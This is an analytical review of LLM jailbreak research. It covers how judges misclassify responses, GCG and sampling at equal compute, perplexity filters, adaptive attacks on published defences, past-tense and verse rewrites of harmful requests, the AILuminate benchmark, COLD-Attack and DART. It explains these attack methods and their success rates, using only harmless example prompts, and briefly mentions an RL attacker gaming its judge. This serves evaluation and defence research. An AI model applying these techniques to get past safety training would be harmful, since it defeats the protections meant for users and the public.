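The formula applies to single responses. If an attack counts as successful when any of its responses is judged harmful, the chance of a false positive grows with the number of responses. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses can therefore be good enough for GCG with one response but useless for an attack that samples 392 responses.

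### Do unreadable suffixes mislead judges?

A judge's error rates can also differ between attacks on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that judges produce more false positives when attacks use unreadable suffixes. A string of gibberish can lead the target model to produce invented or irrelevant text instead of refusing, and Mei and colleagues had found that common judges often misclassify such responses as successes. GCG might make this more likely because it pushes the model to begin by agreeing to help, and a judge could classify an agreeable opening followed by nonsense as compliance.

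The best test of this idea, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), gives mixed results. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, produced by four open models under several attacks. They agreed with the judge on only 22%. (The paper mistakenly reports this as the percentage of harmless responses.) The researchers then ran four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, and most did little better than guessing.

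On Llama 3.1 8B, however, one of these judges, JailJudge, was best at telling harmful responses from harmless ones when the attack was GCG. It ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 64% of the time for GCG and 48% of the time for the REINFORCE version of GCG; guessing would give 50%. Both attacks produce odd-looking suffixes, but the REINFORCE version also uses a judge's scores to guide its search, so it may end up exploiting judges' mistakes.

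Best-of-N also benefited greatly from false positives. In one of the paper's comparisons, it had the highest success rate before correction and the lowest afterwards. The researchers corrected each rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. This lowers the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses. With a precision of 22%, ten independent flagged responses would include at least one real success 92% of the time. The original Best-of-N results don't have the same problem with false positives, because Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged responses by hand.

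The "coin flip" in the title describes how judges perform on difficult cases, not in general. The researchers labelled only flagged responses, which left out most of the plain refusals, and those are easy to judge. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues labelled 2,000 responses without this restriction for *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) and found that HarmBench's classifier was right 92% of the time, with a false positive rate of 4%. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the same classifier's accuracy on unedited requests to Llama 3.1 8B was as low as 45%. A judge can be accurate on a typical response and still be wrong about most of the responses it flags, especially when nearly all attempts fail.

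### Comparisons at equal cost

Two attacks given the same number of responses can still differ in the computation and time they use. Best-of-N needs thousands of responses but no optimisation, while GCG needs a great deal of computation before it samples its first response. Image researchers can compare attacks fairly by limiting how far each one may change the pixels. Text has no such natural limit, so *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing attacks, records queries, elapsed time and computation separately.

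Beyer and colleagues measured this difference on Llama 3.1 8B. One GCG step takes about 90 times as much computation as sampling a response of 256 tokens. The 1,000 plain responses in the table above therefore took about as much computation as 11 GCG steps, and the GCG runs had 250 steps.

Attackers who use GCG should usually optimise less and sample more. At equal computation, adding sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 percentage points. Sampling 100 to 200 responses after a shorter optimisation was the most computationally efficient way to match the harmfulness that the standard attacks achieved with one response, and it cut computation by up to a factor of 100.

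GCG's optimisation did, however, consistently improve its prompts during a run, which sampling couldn't do and most of the other attacks didn't. The improvement came mainly from fewer refusals. Once a model had stopped refusing, further optimisation barely made its responses more harmful, except on the Llama 2 model with extra refusal training.

Beyer and colleagues also checked whether judge errors explained the gains from sampling. People reviewed 400 flagged responses and confirmed 59% of those from single-response tests. Among sampled requests with only one flagged response, they confirmed 54%. Correcting for these errors lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 25% with one response, but only from 65% to 62% with 50. The second drop was smaller because most requests counted as successes under sampling had several flagged responses, so at least one flag was probably correct.

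Boreiko and colleagues compared attacks by counting their computation and limiting how unreadable their prompts could be. They built a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and used it to calculate the perplexity of every stretch of eight tokens in a prompt. Perplexity is low when a stretch is made of common pairs, such as "honey from", and very high when it contains pairs that never occur in ordinary text. They set the perplexity limit so that 99.9% of stretches of natural text would pass.

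This filter stopped ordinary GCG almost completely. The researchers then changed each attack so that it considered only prompts that would pass. They tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | How it builds the prompt | Average ASR, no filter | Average ASR, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Random changes to a suffix inside a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
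| GCG | Gradient-guided changes to a suffix | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | A language model revises an opening text | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Builds a suffix from likely next tokens | 10% | 10% |

Testing the filter only against unmodified attacks would have put GCG last. After adaptation, GCG outperformed the three methods that produce readable text by design. TAP, a relative of PAIR, beat GCG in the tests by Hofer and colleagues, who used GPT-5 to write TAP's attacks. Boreiko and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, a much weaker model, so the ranking of these methods may depend mostly on which model writes the attacks.

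Random search had by far the highest success rate and also used computation most efficiently. Like GCG, it keeps changes that make the target opening more probable, but it doesn't need gradients. Its success doesn't prove that gradients are useless, because random search also had a carefully written template around the request and GCG didn't. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that counting computation leaves out the work that went into such templates. By this measure, an attacker who copied a ready-made jailbreak from a website would have used no computation. Each attack also followed its own stopping rule, so they didn't all use the same amount of computation.

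A fixed limit on the attacker's computation can make a defence look stronger than it is. On Llama 2 7B, random search succeeded on 62% of requests against both the token-pair filter and a filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity, but the second filter took over four times as much computation to beat. It would have looked safer in a test with a tight limit, although a patient attacker would succeed just as often against it.

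### "The Attacker Moves Second"

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, deliberately setting no tight limit on computation. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after testing against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic algorithm given little computation. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

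The study used four kinds of attacker: a gradient method based on GCG, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, and people. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

This is strong evidence that the defences were weaker than their papers suggested, but we can learn much less from it about which attack method is best. The researchers chose the methods they expected to work on each defence, and used the gradient method on only one. On that defence, the gradient method succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. The researchers consider current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text.

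People and the search method attacked some of the same defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time and people succeeded every time, but the figure for people counts a scenario as broken if anyone in the contest broke it. The result shows that automated search misses attacks that people can find, but not that a typical person would beat the search. The reason is the same one that prevents a comparison of one attack's ASR@392 with another's ASR@1 from showing that the first attack is better.

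Nasr and colleagues checked their successes by hand because automated judges proved unreliable. In one experiment, the model trained by reinforcement learning learned to raise its score in a way that had little to do with defeating the defence.

### A sound trial of edits against suffixes

None of these comparisons directly settles whether random edits beat GCG at equal cost. Boreiko and colleagues didn't include random character edits, and the main comparison by Beyer and colleagues covers only attacks that optimise their prompts. A trial could answer the question for an open model by giving each method the same computation on the same requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the costs that Beyer and colleagues measured suggest roughly these budgets per request:

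| Method | Optimisation | Responses sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited request | None | 22,000 |
| Random character edits | None | 13,000, each to a new edit |
| GCG as usually run | 250 steps | 1 |
| GCG with more sampling | 125 steps | 11,000 |

For the same amount of compute, random edits produce fewer responses than the unedited request because the model has to process each new prompt from the beginning. An attacker who samples thousands of responses also needs some way to find the harmful ones, and a judge as large as the target could roughly double the compute needed for each response.

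A second comparison should give every method the same number of responses, say 100, however much computation it uses. This comparison would be more relevant to an attacker who has a powerful computer but faces a provider's limit on queries. On a closed model, GCG could compete only through attacks transferred from another model.

The system prompt, temperature and maximum response length should be the same throughout. If the target has a filter, both attacks should have a chance to adapt to it. The researchers should also remove requests that a model could reasonably answer, and run GCG with several random seeds, since its results vary so widely across replications.

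To correct for judge errors, human raters would label a random sample of responses from each method, including some that the judge hadn't flagged. The raters should see the original request but not the edit or suffix, so they can't tell which attack produced the response. The researchers could then estimate the judge's error rates separately for each method. If one success among thousands of responses is enough to count an attack as successful, they would also need to check the flagged responses by hand. They should publish the success rate at every number of attempts, because the attack that succeeds more often with one attempt may not do so with a thousand.

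## One edit applied to many models: past tense, verse and the AILuminate benchmark

In the simplest controlled experiment on prompt edits, researchers apply the same edit to every request in a set, send the plain and edited versions to the same model, and compare the success rates. Both versions come from the same requests, so an unusually easy set raises both rates. Repeating the experiment on many models shows how far the effect depends on the model. The experiment also needs few queries, because one attempt per request is often enough.

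### Past tense

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench as questions about the past. For example, "Write a guide to collecting honey" would become "How did people collect honey?" They generated up to 20 different rewrites of each request, at temperature 1, and counted the request as a success if the judge flagged at least one response.

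Developers have since replaced all the target models, so these results describe only older models. GPT-4 judged the results in the first three columns, and Llama-3 70B judged those in the last.

| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense | Past tense, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% | 47% |
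| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% | 51% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% | 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% | 65% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% | 56% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% | 50% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% | 50% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the increase. On GPT-4o, a single past-tense rewrite succeeded on 57% of requests. If direct requests have a true one-attempt success rate of 1%, sending each one 20 times could raise the share that succeed at least once to 18% at most.

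The edit almost never worked on some requests. Twenty rewrites succeeded on only 88% of requests, whereas three would have succeeded on 92% if every request had a 57% chance per rewrite. The attack was weaker on harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that make them easy to recognize. It was also less effective on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event.

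The future-tense rewrites were a control, and they show that the past tense matters more for some models than others. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense succeeded on only 5% of requests, compared with 53% for the past tense. On GPT-4o, the future tense succeeded on 61%, so much of the effect there came from something both rewrites share. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety training may include more harmful requests about the future, or that models may treat questions about history as more innocent, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

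The past-tense rule also turns commands into questions, and it can replace a request to write something with a request to describe what people did. The judge scores the response against the original request, which should exclude many answers to a milder question, but the two model judges differ by 23 points on GPT-4o. Rewriting the requests as present-tense questions would show how much the tense itself contributes.

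The o1 models' responses to past-tense requests often contained less specific information than one would expect from the high success rates. OpenAI also screened requests to these models with a separate filter, which blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

### Verse

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, tested a larger change of style on 25 models from nine developers. They first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian. Each describes a short scene and ends with an explicit instruction. A harmless equivalent would be:

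*The keeper lifts the lid where summer hums;*
*describe each step by which the honey comes.*

The researchers sent each of the 20 poems once to each model, and 62% of the responses were unsafe on average. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-5 nano to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is weak evidence about the effect of verse, because the paper gives no success rates for the same requests in prose. The rates for individual models are also imprecise because there were so few poems. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe responses to two of the 20 poems, which is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 32%.

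The second experiment has a proper baseline, the plain version of each request. The researchers took 1,200 requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and had the model DeepSeek-R1 rewrite each one once in verse. DeepSeek-R1 followed a fixed instruction, with five of the handwritten poems as examples of style, and was not allowed to add to the harmful content. Each target model received each plain and verse version once.

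| Developer | Models | Plain requests | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 3 | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All | 25 | 8.1% | 43.1% |

The paper reports the size of the effect inconsistently, as up to 18 times the baseline success rate in the abstract and up to three times in the introduction. The average rate rose about fivefold. Ratios make the edit look most powerful on models that rarely fail without it. Qwen3-Max had the highest ratio, rising from 2.9% to 55.4%, a 19-fold increase. Magistral Medium, a Mistral model, rose by slightly more percentage points, from 22.9% to 77.2%, but only by a factor of 3.4.

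Three open models judged the responses by majority vote. All three were also among the 25 targets, so they sometimes judged their own responses, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. People labelled 600 responses as a check. Bisconti and colleagues report that these labels agreed strongly with the judges but give no figure. They describe their success rates as a likely lower bound, which is hard to accept because they also cite evidence that model judges tend to flag too many responses.

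The researchers didn't test a control rule, although they plan to test narrative, archaic and bureaucratic styles. Without a control, nobody can tell whether metre, metaphor or just unfamiliar wording caused the failures. The most useful control would be to have DeepSeek-R1 rewrite the same requests in ordinary prose. The future-tense results on GPT-4o show how much of an apparent effect such a control can explain.

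Bisconti and colleagues also report that smaller models resist verse better than larger ones from the same developer. This holds for GPT-5, where the success rate was 1.5% for nano, 3.7% for mini and 6.1% for the full model. But the success rate was higher for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (23.3%) than for the larger gpt-oss-120b (8.9%), and Qwen3-32B was more vulnerable than Qwen3-Max.

### Three methods of safety training

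One possible reason for the differences between developers is how they train their models. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) compared three training methods in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a second model, trained to score answers as people would.

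The researchers sent 520 AdvBench requests to seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They could switch three parts of the prompt on or off: a system prompt telling most of the models to be cautious and harmless, an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase if the model knew the answer, and one of four attacks. The attacks were Base64 encoding (a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols), random character edits with 100 attempts, a suffix found by a genetic algorithm, and emotional blackmail. A judge model scored each response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful), and scores of 3 or more counted as successes.

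The table shows the effect of Base64 with the other two parts in use. The published version seems to mix percentages with fractions, since it gives Vicuna's rate as 0.57 without the attack and 8 with it. A fall from 57% to 8% fits the reported p-value of about 10^(−65) far better than a rise from 0.57% to 8%, so this table converts the fractions to percentages.

| Model | Training | Without Base64 | With Base64 |
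|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RLHF | 9% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | RLHF | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Zephyr 7B DPO | DPO | 20% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B Anthropic | DPO | 14% | 8% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | SFT | 80% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B Constitutional AI | SFT | 23% | 85% |
| Vicuna 7B | SFT | 57% | 8% |

On this reading, Base64 lowered the success rate on three of the seven models, perhaps because models this small often fail to decode it. The instruction to begin agreeably had a larger effect. Without that instruction, Base64 succeeded on fewer than 1% of requests on every model, including Zephyr SFT, whose rate fell from 96% to 0%.

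Removing the same instruction also narrowed the gap between training methods under a suffix attack, from 76 percentage points to 21. The attack's success rate fell from 95% to 54% on Zephyr SFT but rose from 19% to 33% on Zephyr DPO.

Machado and colleagues tested these differences with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores from two conditions together and checks whether one condition tends to have higher ranks. All seven differences in the table were significant at the 5% level. However, the test treats the two sets of scores as independent, and they come from the same 520 requests. A paired test, which compares each request's scores under the two conditions, would suit this design better.

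With this many requests, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Under the Base64 attack, removing the cautious system prompt lowered the rate on Zephyr SFT from 96.2% to 92.9% (p = 0.005). Llama 2 has rates of 22.1%, 23.1% and 24.2% in different comparisons for what appears to be the same configuration, so a difference of two points may be only sampling noise.

The two Zephyr models give the best evidence that training matters, because the DPO model is the SFT model with further training. The DPO version was much harder to attack, which agrees with what Meade and colleagues found for adversarial suffixes. Both RLHF models come from Meta, so the study can't separate the effect of RLHF from Meta's choice of data and base model. The RLHF models' rates varied less between prompts, but Machado and colleagues caution that this may not hold for other edits.

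### The AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium of companies and universities, uses the same design with many edits at once. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. It starts from 1,200 requests in 12 hazard categories:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
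- indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, and specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice
- hate, defamation, privacy, intellectual property and sexual content

A program applies each attack once to every request. The attacks, also called tactics, are numbered up to 19 in the results, and all were already public. Some are templates, which place the request inside other text, such as a role-play scenario. The others are encodings, which change how the request is written, for example by putting it in a cipher or a less common language. This version leaves out optimised attacks such as GCG.

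MLCommons has not named the tactics or the papers they came from. It describes them privately to the owners of the tested systems because it believes publishing them would help attackers and compromise the benchmark. Outside researchers therefore can't rerun the test or check whether a tactic preserved the meaning of the requests.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain requests − safe rate on attacked requests

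The safe rate is the share of responses that the judge considers acceptable. Across 39 open-weight models, it averaged 79.9% on plain requests and 60.1% under attack. Every model scored lower under attack. The researchers chose the models from the top 100 open models on a public leaderboard, skipped any that failed to run, and published the results without naming the models.

The benchmark also converts each score into one of five grades by comparing it with a reference model. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades a model "Good" if it responds unsafely to between 7.7% and 23.1% of requests. Under attack, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept their grade.

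The safe rate dropped by between 15 and 26 points in 11 of the 12 hazard categories. For sexual content it dropped by only 6 points, from 59% on plain prompts, which was already the lowest rate of any category. The effect varied much more between tactics. Two lowered the overall score a lot and one barely changed it. Each tactic counts equally, so adding weak tactics would shrink the Resilience Gap without making any model safer.

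### The evaluator's errors

The judge is a single language model with a specially written prompt. On 921 labelled test items, it missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Goel and colleagues chose it from five candidates as the best compromise and acknowledge that it isn't accurate enough for a final version.

These error rates can't hold for the plain requests. A judge that wrongly flags 29.7% of safe responses, and flags unsafe ones at a higher rate, must flag at least 29.7% of all responses, but this judge flagged only 20.1% on plain requests. The test items used attacked prompts, so the judge probably flags a smaller share of safe responses by mistake when the request is unaltered.

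Such a difference could create a large gap by itself. Suppose 14% of responses are unsafe both with and without attacks, and the judge catches 82.9% of them in both cases. If it wrongly flags 10% of safe responses to plain requests and 29.7% of those to attacked requests, the calculation is:

| | Plain | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Safe responses flagged | 8.6% | 25.5% |
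| Total flagged | 20.2% | 37.1% |

The Resilience Gap would then be 17 points, even though the attacks had no effect. This is an extreme case, and the attacks very likely did make many models less safe, but the 19.8-point average does not reliably measure how much.

MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 in early 2026. In February it instead published *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), a method paper with no new scores, and stressed that this was not a benchmark release (MLCommons, 2026). Maple and colleagues explain that they had not measured the judge's reliability separately for each kind of attack, so they could not tell whether an apparent failure came from the target model or from a blind spot in the judge.

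Their paper sorts attacks into four families by how they change the prompt: perturbation, which rewords a request but keeps its meaning; encoding; overt carriers, such as role-play; and composition and ordering, or how an attacker assembles the parts of a prompt. The next benchmark is supposed to generate its attacks with audited code and check the judge on each family. In mid-2026, MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft release.

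### Direction, size and ranking across models

The direction of an edit's effect is most consistent across models when the edited request is still easy to understand and the models usually refuse the original. The past tense raised the success rate on all ten models, and verse raised it on 24 of 25. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate fell from 2.3% to 0.6%, or from about 27 unsafe responses to about 7. Edits that make a request harder to read have less consistent effects, as the Base64 results show. In AILuminate, all but one of the tactics made at least one model safer, although every model was less safe when averaged over all tactics.

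The size of the effect on one model is a poor guide to its size on another. Verse added 68 points on DeepSeek V3.1 and less than one on GPT-5 nano. Knowing a model's developer helps predict the effect more than knowing its size or whether its weights are public, since models from the same developer mostly had similar results.

Model rankings are more consistent within one kind of edit than between kinds. In the poetry study's published rates for 25 models, the handwritten and machine-written poems rank the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between plain requests and machine-written verse is 0.77. Most of this agreement comes from the eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, which did well on both. Among the other 17, the correlation is only 0.38. Grok 4 had the highest attack success rate on plain requests of any model outside Mistral, but the lowest on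 verse among these 17.

A buyer who compared those 17 models only on plain requests would therefore learn little about which ones resist verse. In the past-tense study, R2D2 was the most vulnerable of the ten models, even though its developers had trained it specifically to resist GCG suffixes.

### Training against a published rule

Developers can easily train a model to resist one known prompt edit. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and mixed in ordinary conversations. They then tested the model on the other 50 harmful requests and on 100 harmless requests about similar topics.

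| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense success rate | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The attack stopped working once refusals made up 5% of the mix, but the model then refused about a fifth of the harmless requests. The 2% mix is a better compromise, with an attack success rate slightly below Llama-3 8B's 27% and a wrong-refusal rate far below that model's 19%. The researchers think more training data would improve the trade-off further.

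Specific attack strings may become less effective even faster than rules. Under the Llama judge, GCG suffixes built on Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% to the later GPT-4o. The past tense succeeded on 65% of requests to GPT-4o under the same judge, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch known attacks while leaving their models open to new ones. But GCG suffixes transfer unreliably between models even when nobody has trained against them.

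Training against published examples can't explain all resistance either. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in the poetry study already resisted harmful requests written in verse well before the paper came out, so more general safety measures probably protected them. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, attributes recent progress mainly to developers' effort and investment, and much less to models becoming more capable.

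That effort is still uneven. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness it found in four leading models belonged to a known class of attack with an existing defence. A published attack can therefore keep working against developers who haven't adopted the defence.

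To measure how quickly a rule becomes less effective, researchers would have to apply it to the same requests on each new model, with the same judge. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that could provide some of this evidence. It includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques, and its leaderboard adds new models as they appear. If the success rate fell, developers might have made their models safer in general, or only trained them on the edits in the test. Adding an edit that no developer has seen, such as another tense or literary style, would help distinguish these explanations.

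## Rewriting a prompt within set limits: COLD-Attack and DART

COLD-Attack and DART, like GCG, search for prompts that make the model fail, but they are designed to keep the prompt readable or close to the original request. COLD-Attack gives each requirement a weight, while DART limits how much the prompt may differ from the original.

### COLD-Attack's energy functions

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *COLD-Attack*, adapted an earlier method for generating text under constraints. They express each requirement as an energy function, a formula whose value falls as the prompt meets the requirement better. To rewrite a request x as a new prompt y, COLD-Attack looks for a low total energy:

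E(y) = λ₁ E_att(y) + λ₂ E_flu(y) + λ₃ E_sim(y, x) + λ₄ E_lex(y)

| Term | What it measures | When it is low |
|---|---|---|
| E_att, attack strength | Negative log probability of an agreeable opening, as in GCG | The target model is likely to begin by agreeing |
| E_flu, fluency | Mismatch between the prompt's tokens and a language model's predictions for each position | Each word follows naturally from the words before it |
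| E_sim, closeness | Minus the cosine similarity between the average token embeddings of x and y | The two prompts use related words |
| E_lex, wording | Minus the overlap with a list of words | The prompt contains the listed words, such as "joyful" for positive sentiment |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a token or a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and equals 1 when the directions are the same.

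When COLD-Attack rewrites a prompt, it gives attack strength a weight of 100, fluency 1 and closeness to the original 100. If the attacker wants a particular sentiment, it adds a term for wording, also weighted 100. It can also write a fluent suffix, or a passage that links the request to an instruction about the style of the answer. Both of these tasks leave the request unchanged and don't use the closeness term.

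The weights allow trade-offs between requirements but set no limits. Attack strength and closeness both have a weight of 100, so a rewrite can lose 0.1 of cosine similarity without worsening its overall score if the agreeable opening becomes about 11% more probable (e^0.1 ≈ 1.11).

### From scores to text

Tokens can't change gradually, so COLD-Attack works with a table of scores, called logits, for every vocabulary token at each position in the prompt. It starts with an initial table ỹ and repeats this step 2,000 times:

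new ỹ = ỹ − η ∇E(ỹ) + noise

The gradient ∇E shows how the energy changes with each score, and η is the step size. Subtracting the gradient moves the scores towards lower energy, while the noise helps the search escape poor solutions. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics. The noise starts strong and weakens in stages.

The program then converts the scores into 20 tokens. At each position, it picks the highest-scoring token from those a language model predicts are most likely to come next. GCG tests hundreds of token swaps at every step, whereas COLD-Attack converts its scores to text only once. Guo and colleagues report that COLD-Attack takes about 20 minutes per request on one V100 graphics processor, compared with more than three hours for GCG.

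COLD-Attack offers control over the prompt but still needs the target model's gradients, so it is a white-box attack. Random character edits offer such control without gradients.

### Results on 2023 models

Guo and colleagues tested four open models with 7 billion parameters, all of them now old, on 50 AdvBench requests. The table gives success rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Target model | Request alone | GPT-4 paraphrase | COLD-Attack rewrite | COLD-Attack suffix | GCG suffix |
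|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 30% | 22% | 80% | 86% | 92% |
| Guanaco | 26% | 24% | 78% | 84% | 84% |
| Mistral | 4% | 6% | 90% | 90% | 42% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 4% | 74% | 66% | 68% |

Rewording alone can't explain why the rewrites worked, because GPT-4's paraphrases did no better than the original requests, apart from one extra success on Mistral. COLD-Attack's suffixes were far more readable than GCG's, with an average perplexity of 25 to 33 compared with 407 to 5,740. On all 520 AdvBench requests, the success rates for suffixes were within 7 points of those in the table.

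COLD-Attack had one advantage in the comparison with GCG. It produced eight prompts per request, and GPT-4 picked the one with the most harmful response, while GCG produced a single suffix.

Extra requirements often weakened the attack. Raising the weight on fluency lowered the success rate on Llama 2. Requiring positive words in the rewrite cut the rate on Mistral from 90% to 60%, though requiring negative words left it at 90%. On Llama 2, the success rate was 58% with positive words and 40% with negative words, but the test used only 50 requests, so the difference could be due to chance.

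The main tests also left out the developers' system prompts. After users pointed this out, Guo and colleagues repeated the suffix test with the system prompts included. The success rate fell from 66% to 38% on Llama 2 and from 90% to 64% on Mistral, but hardly changed on Vicuna. The researchers suspect that the competing requirements stop the search from making the agreeable opening probable enough. GCG, which optimises only for that opening, reached a much lower attack loss.

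The suffixes transferred to some extent, succeeding on 16% to 32% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 30% to 36% of those to GPT-4. Without a suffix, the requests succeeded 2% and 6% of the time, respectively.

### DART: bounded noise on a reference prompt

A developer may want to know how a model handles a particular set of prompts and small variations on them. Nöther, Singla and Radanović (2025), in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, designed DART (Diffusion for Auditing and Red-Teaming) for this task. The tester supplies reference prompts, which may be harmless, and DART looks for the most damaging version near each one:

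maximise the average of R(P, M(P′)), subject to dist(P, P′) ≤ ε for every P

Here P is a reference prompt, P′ is the edited version, M(P′) is the target model's response, and R scores how harmful that response is. The condition on the right is the proximity constraint, which limits each edited prompt to a distance of at most ε from P.

DART measures this distance in embedding space. It represents the whole prompt as one embedding and changes it by a noise vector. A small language model learns which noise to use, by repeating these steps:

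1. An encoder turns the reference prompt P into an embedding e.
2. The small model reads P and e and predicts a noise vector μ. The program draws the actual noise n at random from around μ, so that it tries different edits.
3. A tool called vec2text turns the changed embedding, e − n, back into text.
4. The target model responds, and a classifier scores the response for toxicity.
5. Reinforcement learning makes noise that led to high scores more likely. A penalty proportional to max(0, ‖μ‖ − ε) discourages noise vectors longer than ε.

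After training, DART uses μ itself, so it produces one edit for each reference prompt. The method is black-box because training requires only the target model's responses. Training took between one and a half and three hours per target model.

The limit is looser in practice than in the formula. A penalty discourages long noise vectors but doesn't rule them out, and it applies to the noise instead of the final text. Since vec2text reconstructs text only approximately, the edited prompt can be farther from the original than ε.

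In one published example, the original prompt was a question about the words that the comedian George Carlin thought nobody could say on television. Vicuna answered with a short biography. An edit under the tightest limit garbled the question's grammar, but Vicuna answered the edited version by listing the swear words.

### Success as the limit loosens

Nöther and colleagues tested three target models that were already old: a version of GPT-2 trained to follow instructions, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows results for reference prompts written by human red-teamers. The last column shows the share of flagged responses that the researchers themselves labeled as still related to the original prompt.

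| Target model | Limit ε | Success rate | Cosine similarity to original | Flagged responses still related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No edit | 2.3% | 1.00 | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 0.1 | 3.8% | 0.87 | 92% |
| GPT-2 | 0.5 | 15.4% | 0.73 | 83% |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 42.0% | 0.53 | 64% |
| Vicuna | No edit | 1.6% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0.1 | 2.5% | 0.86 | 98% |
| Vicuna | 0.5 | 3.9% | 0.74 | 82% |
| Vicuna | 2 | 43.2% | 0.48 | 53% |
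| Llama 2 | No edit | 0.2% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0.1 | 0.8% | 0.89 | 100% |
| Llama 2 | 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.73 | 84% |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 3.4% | 0.43 | 39% |

Under the tightest limit, DART found few failures that the unedited prompts had not already caused. The loosest limit produced many more on Vicuna, but nearly half of the flagged responses were no longer related to the original prompt. Multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged responses that were still related gives 2.4%, 3.2% and 23% for Vicuna, from the tightest limit to the loosest. Looser edits therefore find more relevant failures, though far fewer than the raw success rate would give.

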